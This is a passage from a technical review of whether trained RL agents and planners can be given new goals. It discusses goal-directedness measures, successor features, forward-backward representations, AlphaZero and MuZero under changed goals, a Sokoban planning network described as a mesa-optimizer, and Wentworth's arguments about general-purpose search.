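A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69 for the cheese goal, because its behaviour is just as predictable. So MEG doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks an exit from the reversed corridor agent that avoids it. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, and easy goals tend to score lower. In a small gridworld, perfect agents got a lower MEG as the target area grew from one square to four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

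A tester could still use MEG in a retargeting test by computing it for the old and new goals, before and after the change, in situations where the two goals call for different actions. After a successful change, MEG should be lower for the old goal and higher for the new one. So far, the method is practical only in small environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a simpler test that, like MEG, describes a policy as it stands. It checks whether the policy is close to optimal for many reward functions that give reward in only a few states.

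*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That criticism has less force against a retargetability score, because the tester chooses the goals instead of inferring them from behaviour. The tester still has to use judgement in choosing the goal family, which is a good reason to publish the family with the score.

### A reporting checklist

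A report on a retargeting test should give:

- the goal family, with the number of held-out goals of each kind and the threshold for counting a goal as reached, all fixed before the test
- how the tester set each goal, and which parts of the system stayed the same
- the raw result, floor and ceiling for every goal, and the method behind each ceiling
- the normalized scores goal by goal, with a separate average for each kind of held-out goal
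- breadth at two or more thresholds
- the share of attempts that reached the goal, next to any per-step measure, with the lengths of the routes
- the cost of each further goal, separate from the one-off cost of finding out how to set goals
- each disturbance, with the scores before and after it
- the scores on the old goals after the change
- the number of trials and training seeds, with a margin of error for each score

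## Systems that take new goals without searching

A corridor agent with a stored list for each exit can take new goals without searching. A table that stores one action for each pair of state and goal can handle far more goals. Suppose a warehouse robot moves on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. With 400 possible positions and 400 possible goals, its table has 160,000 entries. The robot looks up the entry for its current square and goal, makes the stored move, and repeats this until it arrives. If the entries are right, it takes a shortest route between any two squares, even around shelves, without comparing routes. The designer may have filled the table by running A* on every pair, but that search finished before the robot started moving.

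This robot gets a perfect score on any test whose goals are all in its table. It is also fully competent, unlike the random and numerical choosers that met Turner and Tadepalli's definition. Testing it on a held-out goal would reveal that the robot relies on its table, which has no column for that goal.

A learned version of the table may not have this weakness. If the warehouse has no shelves, a short rule can replace all 160,000 entries: move sideways until the column matches the goal's, then up or down until the row does. A goal-conditioned policy trained on a tenth of the squares might learn this rule and would then reach the other squares too, so success on held-out goals doesn't prove search either.

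### Separating where a policy leads from what is wanted

The corridor agent's stored values were good for only one reward because each number combined where the agent would go with what it would earn there. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two apart. They describe each step by a list of features φ and write the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. The weights w state what is wanted. Since w is the same at every step, it can be taken out of the sum that defines a state's value:

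V(s) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s) · w

Here ψ(s), the successor features, is the sum of the features encountered by following a policy from state s, with later features weighted less according to the discount γ. The system has to learn ψ only once for each policy. It can then compute values for a new w with one multiplication.

For example, a corridor has five squares, numbered from the left, with an exit at each end and a side branch off square 3 that leads to a third exit. There is one feature for leaving by each exit (left, right, side), and the discount is 0.9. The agent stands on square 2 and has two stored policies, "go left" and "go right". Going left gets it out in two steps, so ψ is (0.9, 0, 0). Going right takes four steps, so ψ is (0, 0.729, 0).

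| What the owner wants | w | Value of "go left" | Value of "go right" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | (1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | Left |
| Right exit | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.729 | Right |
| Either end, but the right pays double | (1, 2, 0) | 0.9 | 1.458 | Right |
| Anything but the left exit | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.9 | 0 | Right |
| Side exit | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | No preference |

The agent handles four of these goals with two policies. It fails on the side exit because neither policy turns into the branch, so both have value zero for that goal.

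### Choosing among stored policies

Barreto and colleagues call this way of choosing generalized policy improvement. At every step, the agent works out the value of each action a under each stored policy i and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w ]

The resulting policy is provably at least as good as the best stored policy from every state, apart from a loss in performance due to errors in the estimates. It can also be better than all of the stored policies, because the agent chooses among them again at each step.

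Comparing stored policies is technically a search, but a very small one. The only candidates are the policies learned in training, and the agent never considers following one for a while and then switching to another.

A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for a new goal. If wⱼ are the goals it has already solved, φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list, and ε is the error in the estimates, then:

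shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance from w to the nearest wⱼ + ε)

With a discount of 0.9, the first factor is 20. Suppose the corridor agent has solved "left exit", its estimates are exact, and the new goal adds a reward of 0.01 for the right exit. The shortfall is then at most 0.2. If the added reward is 0.05, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because no return in this corridor exceeds 1. The theorem therefore guarantees good results only for goals very close to old ones, although the agent may do well on others. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some guarantees hold even for rewards that aren't weighted sums of the features.

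Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach 4 of 12 targets, and it also got better at reaching the other 8, which it had never practised. But they had given the agent the distances to all 12 targets as features, and those features could express every test goal.

### From any reward to a policy

Choosing features by hand is impractical if the owner might want the agent to go anywhere, since each place would need its own feature. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, have the network learn them. Their forward-backward representation consists of two learned functions. F(s, a, z) summarizes where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows policy π_z, and B(s′) summarizes how an agent can get to s′. Training adjusts them until F(s, a, z) · B(s′) estimates how much time the agent will spend at s′, with later visits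 counting for less and an adjustment for how common s′ is in the data. No reward is involved at this stage. To use the result:

1. Take a sample of states from training and average r(s) × B(s) over them. This gives a list of numbers, z, that stands for the reward r.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

This works because F(s, a, z) · z is the value of action a under policy π_z for that reward. The policy always takes the action with the highest value under the policy itself, which makes it optimal. So if training is perfect, the agent has an optimal policy for every reward, and to choose an action it only has to compare one number per action. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent gets no further training or planning for the new reward.

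To send the agent to a place g, the owner sets z to B(g). Adding B for two places sends the agent to the nearer one, and subtracting a multiple of B for a forbidden place makes it avoid that place. Touati and Ollivier show example routes for both kinds of request in mazes and in the game Ms. Pacman, but they don't report success rates. An ordinary goal-conditioned policy can't handle either request because it accepts only one target at a time.

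The length of z limits what it can express. With 25 numbers, the agent in one maze often stopped right next to its goal because the representation did not clearly distinguish neighbouring squares. About 100 were enough to navigate in Ms. Pacman. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least one number for every state-action pair. The warehouse has four moves per square, so it would need at least 1,600. With a shorter z, the value estimates for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. Touati and Ollivier argue, however, that four numbers are enough for plain navigation on a two-dimensional grid.

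Training is also less reliable than the theory suggests. In a world with only three states and three actions, Zheng and colleagues found that the standard method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. They suggest the errors persist because F and the policy depend on each other, so each keeps changing the other's target. A simpler version, which learns about one fixed policy and then improves on it once, raised the score of a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645. But it scored 3 out of 100 at moving a single cube to requested places, and the best of the seven methods they compared scored 30.

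### A humanoid that takes goals on request

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, the best-known system of this kind. A behavioural foundation model is an agent that trains without rewards and can later produce a policy for whatever reward it is given. Meta Motivo controls a simulated human body and learned by practising in the simulator, with about 29 hours of motion-capture recordings to keep its movements human-like. It was tested on 45 rewards, such as those for jumping or moving forward, and 50 poses.

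| Method | Work for each new goal | Average return | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate agent trained for each goal | A full training run | 249.7 | 98% |
| A search that uses the true simulator | At least 30 minutes per episode | 178.5 | 73% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million weights | About 12 seconds, including the episode | 151.7 | 48% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million weights | Not stated | 179.9 | 66% |

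The larger model, which didn't plan when it acted, matched the search on rewards and nearly matched it on poses. A tester couldn't tell from these scores alone which system searches. Searching didn't guarantee a good score either. The same search did poorly when it used a learned model instead of the true simulator, and Diffuser, which builds whole plans, averaged 85.3 and took about five hours per episode.

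Meta Motivo performs poorly on movements far from its training recordings, such as those on the ground. It senses only its own body, so it can't find its way around a room or handle objects. Tirinzoni and colleagues expect that harder versions of such tasks might require planning or fast adaptation at the time of use.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought the approach to a real humanoid robot, which accepted rewards, poses and motions as goals without retraining. In simulation, the average pose error was 1.10 for poses from the collection used in training and 1.47 for poses from another collection. For difficult poses, the researchers kept the network unchanged and searched for a better z by trying many candidates in the simulator.

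### Goals that the features leave out

A tester can distinguish these systems from a search by giving them a goal their features can't express. For example, no choice of w makes the corridor agent stop on square 4, because all three features concern exits, but a route-finder with a map of the corridor could go there at once. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features, fitting the weights recovers it exactly and the resulting policy is optimal. In the worst case, the reward has nothing in common with the features, and the fitted weights are all zero. Learned features can also collapse, and then the agent does poorly on many goals. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports such a collapse in features trained to predict the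 next state.

But an agent that fails here may still have a suitable policy. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) took four kinds of model, including Meta Motivo, and tried different values of z on the new task while keeping each model's policy network frozen. Performance rose by 10–40% within a few tens of episodes, so the networks already contained better policies than the ones selected by the formula for turning a reward into z.

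### Old parts in a new order

Forward-backward agents can combine goals, such as reaching one place while avoiding another. Goals that require several stored policies in sequence are harder. Suppose the left end of the corridor is now a dead end with a key, and the right exit is locked. The policy "go left" gets the key but never returns with it, and "go right" ends at the locked door. Both have value zero, so generalized policy improvement gives no reason to start either. A search over sequences would find "go left, then go right", which from square 2 reaches the exit in six steps and has a value of 0.59.

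Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, made this comparison on simulated robots. They froze a set of goal-conditioned policies and trained a model to predict where the robot would be after following each one for some time. Their planner uses these predictions to score hundreds of sequences of subgoals, starts on the best, and replans along the way. On long tasks, the planner did 89% better on average than generalized policy improvement with the same policies and predictions. One policy that never arranged four cubes by itself succeeded 76% of the time when the planner chose its subgoals.

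The search still depended on good components. In the giant maze, the same type of policy improved only from 0% to 3%. Step size also mattered, since the planner's advantage over searching through single actions was even larger, at 201%.

Giving a system a goal that requires a sequence it hasn't tried is therefore a better test for search than giving it another destination. The test isn't conclusive, because a system trained on enough sequences could have stored the answers to such goals too.

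### When the surroundings change

Successor features record where a policy leads, so they go out of date when the surroundings change. If someone blocks the right exit, ψ for "go right" becomes wrong on all five squares, while a map needs only one correction. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of a behavioural foundation model, which produces policies "for a given dynamical system".

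Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, measured the effect. They trained forward-backward agents on recordings from several versions of an environment, then tested them on new versions:

| Agent | New room layouts | New point mazes | New wind directions | Lower friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
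| Told which training version it is in | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Works out the version from a short recording | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The standard agent did badly even on the layouts it had trained on, because the best move from a given square depends on where the doors are, and the agent had learned an average over all the layouts. The second agent did very well on those layouts, with 0.90 for the rooms, but had no label for a new layout. The third agent turns a recording of random movement in the new environment into an extra input, which recovered much of the lost performance without adding any search.

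Whether a system adapts to new surroundings therefore doesn't prove whether it searches. A* searches, but with an old map it will also send its user to the bricked-up exit. For a fair comparison, a tester has to give both systems the same information about the change.

### Is a broad enough mapping as good as a search?

Someone might reply that the difference hardly matters. A stored mapping that covers enough goals is general-purpose in practice, because its owner can ask for any of them and get competent behaviour within seconds. Touati and Ollivier come close to this view when they describe their representation as, in a sense, a compact encoding of the solutions to all possible planning problems in an environment.

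The reply is strongest for someone who only wants to control a trained system. Wentworth's plan for retargeting the search requires a place inside the network where a new goal can be written. In a forward-backward agent, z is such a place, and it works whether or not the network that takes it as input does any searching. The reply also fits the humanoid results, where the larger model matched a search on average return.

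The evidence that these systems can take new goals is weaker for goals and surroundings that nobody has tested. Each on/off switch in an environment doubles the number of states, so ten switches multiply it by 1,024, and an exact forward-backward representation must grow at the same rate. A search may also take far longer in such an environment, but it only has to handle the goal at hand. A shorter representation can still do well if the goals have a lot in common, as destinations on an open grid do. Success on some goals doesn't show where a shorter representation will stop working, and the agent gives no more warning of failure than a goal-conditioned policy does.

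When the stored policy wasn't good enough, the people who built these systems searched over values of z or over sequences of policies. The reply therefore holds for a stated family of goals in an unchanging environment, and a tester can establish that much by trying those goals. To find out whether a system searches, the tester needs other evidence, such as whether it does better with more time to compute.

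## Why a planner can search well and still not take new goals

A planner that does better with more time to compute is probably searching, but it may still fail a retargeting test. Most tasks are too long to search to the end, so the search stops after some number of steps and uses a stored estimate of how good its last position is. If training fitted that estimate to one reward, the old goal keeps influencing the plan after the stated goal changes.

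The route-finder doesn't have this problem, because A* keeps going until it reaches the destination. A search that stops early has to choose between unfinished routes using the stored estimate. The chess program Stockfish, for example, uses a learned evaluation to score the positions where its search stops, as Taufeeque and colleagues note.

### Old values in a longer corridor

Suppose a corridor has seven cells, numbered 1 to 7, and an agent can move left or right. It trained with a reward of 1 for entering cell 7, which ended the episode. With a discount of 0.9, the stored value of each cell s from 1 to 6 is

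V(s) = 0.9^(6−s)

Cell 6 therefore has value 1, cell 5 has 0.9 and cell 2 has about 0.66. Cell 7 has value 0 because no reward remained after the agent reached it.

The owner now moves the reward from cell 7 to cell 1 and puts the agent in cell 4. The agent has an accurate map and knows about the new reward. Before each move, it tries every sequence of d moves and scores each one by the new rewards along the way plus the stored value of the cell where it ends:

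score = r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + … + 0.9^(d−1) r_d + 0.9^d V(last cell)

A sequence that reaches cell 1 ends there, with nothing added.

| Search depth | Plan | Ends in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Right, right | Cell 6 | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
| 2 steps | Left, right | Cell 4 | 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66 |
| 2 steps | Left, left | Cell 2 | 0.81 × 0.66 = 0.53 |
| 3 steps | Left, left, left | Cell 1, the new goal | 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 |
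| 3 steps | Right, right, left | Cell 5 | 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.66 |
| 3 steps | Right, right, right | Cell 7 | 0.73 × 0 = 0 |

With two steps, the agent goes right and then stays near the old goal. It never reaches cell 3, because from cell 4 the search always chooses to go right. With three steps, the agent goes left at once and reaches the new goal.

One extra step makes this much difference because no stored value is above 1. A plan that reaches the new goal within d steps scores at least 0.9^(d−1), while any other plan scores at most 0.9^d, which is lower. So the search always chooses a plan that reaches the new goal if there is one within d steps, and otherwise the new goal has no effect on the choice.

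This also depends on the size of the new reward. If the reward in cell 1 were only 0.5, reaching it in three steps would score 0.405. That is less than the 0.66 for ending in cell 5, so the agent would choose cell 5 even though its search had found the new goal.

The two-step agent's search procedure, map and record of the new reward are all correct, but a tester who saw it stay near cell 7 might conclude that it can't search for new goals.

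### AlphaZero: which moves to try, and how to score them

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, stores the old goal in two places. Its network takes a position s and returns a value v(s) and a policy π(a|s). The program then runs many simulations from the current position. In each one, it repeatedly picks the move with the highest

Q(s,a) + C π(a|s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

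Here Q is the average value found so far after move a, N(s) is how often the simulations have visited the position, N(s,a) is how often they have tried the move there, and C sets the weight given to exploration. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it with v, and the program averages that score into Q for every move on the way there. After a fixed number of simulations, the program plays the move it tried most often.

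The policy can keep a good move out of the search almost entirely. Suppose the network has learned to go right and gives left a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that C is 1, right has a steady average value of 0.81, and an untried move is valued at 0. The search then runs about 6,800 simulations before it first tries left. If the policy gave both moves the same probability, the search would try left after five simulations.

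In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) gave AlphaZero-style programs an inverted goal. In the board game Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In Misère Hex, whoever makes the connection loses. Soemers and colleagues trained one network on each game, then had each network play the other game against the network trained for that game. The search ran 800 simulations per move and followed the new game's rules, so it correctly identified the winner whenever a simulation reached the end of the game. On the same 11×11 board, neither transferred network won any of its 300 games.

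The opponent in each match was an expert at the new goal, so a transferred network could score zero and still play better than chance. A network trained on a 13×13 board also won no games of standard Hex on the 11×11 board, although its goal hadn't changed. But the networks in the inverted test had already been trained with the same board and pieces, and searching under the correct rules still didn't win them a single game. Reversing the sign of every stored value might not have helped much either, because the values are based on both players trying to connect, and players trying to avoid connecting will choose different moves from the same position.

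Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) found in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* that more search doesn't quickly correct bad values. They changed the map instead of the goal, which also makes stored values wrong. Their agent had to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, through a gap in each of two walls. In training, one gap was on the left and the other on the right. In the hardest tests, the gaps swapped sides, and standard AlphaZero did badly even with a relatively large search budget.

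This happens because the agent gets no penalty for running into a wall. It stays where it is, and only the discount lowers the plan's score. With the discount of 0.95, it takes 14 bumps to halve a value that is too high.

Tamassia and Böhmer kept the old network but changed the search in three ways. They set C to 0, which removes the policy from the formula, reused the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next, and stopped simulated routes from visiting the same place twice. The new agent took nearly optimal routes even with a small budget. When they allowed repeat visits again, its score fell to almost zero whatever the budget. In one position, even a search tree of 512 nodes never got past the wall.

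With the ban on repeat visits, a deeper search would take little compute in the seven-cell corridor too, because only two plans would remain from cell 4, all left and all right. But a two-step search would still choose to go right, because it would not reach the new goal.

The method may also work less well for a new goal than for a new map. In the mazes, the goal stayed in its corner, so the values near it were still correct and could guide the search once it got past the walls. With a new goal, those values would be wrong too.

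A new goal can also lead the search to positions that rarely or never came up in training. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's value estimates with the true value of every legal position in a game. The estimates generalized poorly to rare and unseen positions. In one position, the policy chose a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss, so the two outputs can conflict even on the goal they were trained for.

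### MuZero: a model that was learned for the old reward

AlphaZero has the true rules of the game, so it can recognize a new goal once the search gets there. Its successor MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced, has to learn how its world works, and the old goal affects what it learns. MuZero's network has three parts:

- One part turns an observation into a list of numbers z, the hidden state.
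- Another takes z and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward.
- The last takes z and returns a policy and a value.

Training runs this model forward along recorded episodes and corrects its predictions of reward, value and policy. The hidden state only has to support these predictions. Suppose a room contains a lamp that never affected the reward. The model can make all its predictions perfectly without keeping track of the lamp. If the owner later wants the lamp switched on, someone could train a new reward output, but the hidden state may not record whether the lamp is on.

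In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts the results of actions MuZero wouldn't normally take. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For states the agents normally reach, the researchers went through every possible sequence of four actions (eight for the pole) and compared the predicted rewards with the true ones. In all three tasks, the less likely MuZero was to take a sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

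To isolate the model's contribution to planning, they then replaced the value estimates at the end of each simulation with random play inside the model. One version of the search used the trained policy to choose which actions to try, and the other gave every action the same probability. Without the policy, the search partly worked on the pole task but failed completely on the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the policy and enough simulations, the search did better than the policy alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not on Breakout.

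The policy therefore seems to keep the search to actions for which the model is accurate. For the pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the model's errors along the simulated routes were smaller when the policy guided the search. This makes the policy harder to remove from MuZero than from AlphaZero. Tamassia and Böhmer improved some of their AlphaZero results by removing it from the search, but without it MuZero may search where its model is wrong.

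He and colleagues kept the old reward throughout, so their experiments don't directly test how well search works for a new goal. It would probably do worse, because a new goal will often require action sequences that the old policy rarely takes.

MuZero may also depend less on search after training than its design suggests. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) compares the full system, which searches during both training and testing, with versions that search only during training. According to He and colleagues' summary of the main finding, search helps mostly by giving the policy better data and targets to learn from, and in most tasks searching at test time adds little. In those tasks, most of the planning is already built into the policy when a tester changes the goal.

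In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on either 10 or 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then tested it on tasks with new reward functions. For comparison, they trained a similar agent that learns values but has no model and doesn't search.

| Tasks | MuZero, 10 training tasks | MuZero, 45 training tasks | No model, 10 training tasks | No model, 45 training tasks |
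|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 97.6% | 77.2% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| New tasks | 26.5% | 17.7% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| New tasks after 10 million more training steps | 94.1% | 76.7% | 80.1% | 78.1% |

MuZero did better on new tasks than the agent without a model, but it still failed at most of them. Anand and colleagues suggest that its training data covered too little outside the old tasks, and that the model gave too much weight to features that mattered for those tasks. They also trained a version of MuZero to reconstruct the camera image, which should make the hidden state keep more information. This version scored 25.0% and 18.5% on new tasks, about the same as MuZero without reconstruction.

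The low scores may have a simpler explanation. MuZero had to infer each new task from its last 15 frames, and it can't plan for a task it hasn't inferred. The results show that MuZero didn't pick up new tasks unaided, but they don't show how well it would have planned if given the new reward.

### How the Sokoban network plans

The designers of AlphaZero and MuZero built the search procedure themselves, but in the recurrent Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed, something like a search developed during training. The network has 1.28 million weights and trained on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. Giving it more time to compute, by showing it the first position ten times before it moves, raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%. It also learned to walk in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute.

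Its plans are mostly in 59 of its 96 channels. These include the box-movement and agent-movement channels from the earlier edits, with at least one for each direction. The network builds a plan for a box as follows:

1. Filters mark a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target, so paths start at both ends.
2. Other filters lengthen each path one square at a time. They favour straight lines and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
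3. Negative signals at walls and targets stop the paths from growing through them.
4. At a dead end, the negative signal spreads back along the path and weakens it, until another branch at an earlier fork becomes stronger.
5. When two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

The experimenters tested several of these steps by interfering with them. When they cut the connections between the channels for "down" and "right", two equally good paths both stayed active. When they turned the negative signal at a dead end into a positive one, the network drew a path straight through the wall. They repeated this second test on 512 levels, at moments when a path was fading. The change prevented the fading in 85% of cases for channels representing later moves and 49% for those representing imminent moves.

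A* stores its routes separately from the values it uses to compare them, but this network uses the same activations for both. The active channel determines where the box goes, and the strength of its activation determines whether the network keeps that path.

The values don't quite match the training reward, which favored short paths by subtracting 0.1 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a 13-square path and a 7-square path to the same target, both two squares from completion. The network chose the longer path because that path's activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter path. It seems to choose whichever path connects first, which is normally the shorter one because paths grow at a fixed speed.

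The network accepts new target positions, since every level has its own layout, but it can fail on larger grids because its signals fade as the path gets longer. The original network could solve zig-zag levels only up to 15×15 squares. Multiplying some of its weights by 1.2 let it solve them up to 25×25. So if the network fails to reach a distant target, the reason may be a weak signal rather than difficulty with the goal.

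The network has no input that specifies what should happen at a target. The rule that boxes belong on targets is built into the filters that start, extend and stop the paths. The edits in earlier sections changed the network's plans but not this rule. Nobody appears to have tested whether the network can be given another kind of goal, such as lining the boxes up along a wall. In *Searching for Goals*, Bush judges that the Sokoban environment makes retargeting infeasible, which is a reason for the lack of tests but not evidence that the network failed one.

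### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal, which may differ from its training goal. Taufeeque and colleagues base the claim on the network's planning process and on its learned values, which don't depend on path length, although the training reward did.

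Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have since described the values more cautiously. The abstract of the 2026 conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, refers to a "planning-like algorithm" and doesn't mention a value function. In their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they still call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but with only "sort of a value function".

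Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if a mesa-optimizer only has to build possible plans and select among them by some standard. It is harder to defend if the system must also represent its goal separately from its planning, because nobody has found such a representation in this network. The explanation is also incomplete, since it covers only one network, 21 of the channels have no clear meaning, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

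Even if the network is a mesa-optimizer, it may not be retargetable. Its goal could be so mixed up with its planning machinery that there is no separate part to replace.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is to relearn the values and the policy for the new goal. Soemers and colleagues trained their standard Hex network on Misère Hex for another 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 CPU cores. It then won 98% of its games against the network trained only on Misère Hex, although it had trained for twice as long in total. Earlier training can also interfere with learning the new goal. A network that first learned standard Hex on a 19×19 board won only 3% of its games after the same retraining.

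This counts as retargeting only if "planning machinery" means the search code alone, and then the 20 hours are part of the time it takes to give the planner the new goal.

Searching deeper doesn't require changing the network, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with depth. For a goal 20 steps away, there are about a million sequences with two moves to choose from at each step, and about a trillion with four. Banning repeat visits can greatly reduce this number, but this is harder when positions vary continuously, because two positions are almost never exactly the same. In MuZero, a deeper search also relies on worse predictions. He et al. found that the model's errors grow with the number of steps, even for MuZero's own policy.

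An easier change is to set all the stored values to zero. This removes the old goal's influence but gives the planner no information about the new goal. In the corridor, every two-step plan from cell 4 would score 0, so the agent would have no reason to go either way.

The third repair is to make the values depend on the goal, as universal value functions do. For a goal at cell 1, the correct values in the corridor are

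V(s, 1) = 0.9^(s−2)

Going left twice then scores 0.81 and going right twice scores 0.53, so even a two-step search sends the agent in the correct direction. The policy also needs the goal as an input, or it may still keep the correct moves out of the search. In MuZero, the part that predicts rewards needs the goal as well.

This repair requires the network to train on many goals before anyone knows which one the owner will want. It can work very well within the family of goals the network trained on. When Anand and colleagues trained agents on goal-conditioned robot tasks and tested them on new goals, both MuZero and the agent without a model performed perfectly or nearly so. For a goal outside the family, the values may be wrong again, and the agent can rely on its search only if the goal is within range of the search.

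A tester can use the same changes to find out why a planner failed. If the planner reaches the new goal with a deeper search, or when given correct values, then its search could already handle that goal and the old value estimates caused the failure. If it still fails with correct values, an accurate model and a policy that lets it try every move, the fault is more likely in the search itself.

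## Whether training favours search that serves many goals

AlphaZero and MuZero search because their designers built the search procedure. Most other networks would have to develop one during training, and it might serve only the goal they trained on. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) gave four reasons to expect a search that accepts many goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, had doubted this in the comments on Wentworth's earlier proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

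### Compact solutions and varied tasks

Wentworth's first reason is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution depends on only some of a network's weights, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it. A solution that uses fewer weights therefore fills a larger share of the possible settings, so training is more likely to find it. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and each weight a solution uses must stay within a tenth of its range. A solution that uses 400 weights fills 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the space and one that uses 500 fills 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the first region is 10¹⁰⁰ times larger.

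Search can be very compact. *Searching for Search* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a program that looks ahead through the consequences of chess moves could be much shorter than a book of optimal openings and still arrive at the same moves. Hubinger and colleagues had used this argument in 2019 as a reason to expect mesa-optimizers. Wentworth's second reason, which builds on it, is that a network that has to do well at many tasks saves weights by using a few general parts instead of a separate part for each.

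Ivan Vendrov replied that training doesn't select for short descriptions. In the standard explanation, networks generalize because training keeps their weights small, and small weights needn't amount to a short program. Vendrov also asked why, if so many weights are free, developers could shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before its performance collapsed. Much smaller models have since outperformed GPT-3, which makes that figure less convincing, though they were also trained better. Lucius Bushnaq answered that the region would be very large even if only half the directions were free, and that a free direction may mix many weights, so developers can't simply delete it. By Bushnaq's calculations, networks that compute fewer independent features occupy larger regions, which is at least a kind of compactness.

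A bigger problem for the argument is that search uses compute and memory, as Vendrov points out in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*. Vendrov adds that the case for search is much weaker when a network has a fixed amount of compute. For the warehouse robot, A* is far shorter than the table but takes longer to choose a move. In a warehouse without shelves, the rule of moving sideways and then up or down is shorter than either and involves no search. Compactness therefore favours search only if no short rule works and the network has enough compute to run the search.

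Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations they couldn't have memorized a response to, and that if failure is fatal, this creates a direct pressure towards generality. Wentworth agreed. But an agent can face new situations while its goal stays the same. The cheese-seeking network and the Sokoban network each trained on a huge number of layouts with a single reward. Such training favours the ability to handle unfamiliar layouts, but hardly favours the ability to accept another goal. The second argument supports retargetability only if the training tasks differ in what the agent should achieve.

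### Calling the search on subproblems

Wentworth's third reason could apply even to a network with one goal. A planner that always has to reach Seattle still needs routes to Sacramento and Portland on the way, so it benefits from a search that accepts any city and can call itself on each part of the trip. *Searching for Search* makes the same point.

This works best if the network can use one part repeatedly. A transformer runs each layer only once per prediction, so to use a subroutine five times in a row, it has to learn five copies. Vendrov therefore accepted the recursion argument only for recurrent networks. *Searching for Search* adds that the number of layers strictly limits the number of successive steps. This limit matters less now that language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They read back what they have written, so they can apply the same weights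 to one subproblem after another.

The recurrent Sokoban network behaves partly as Wentworth would expect, since the same filters extend a path towards a target anywhere on the grid. But its subproblems are all about getting a box from one square to another. A network that searches recursively needs to accept the goals that come up as subproblems, and these may not include the goal its owner has in mind. In Bush's 2025 experiments, each of the Craftax agent's goals seemed to have its own weights, although the agent should have been a better case because gathering wood is a step towards many other achievements.

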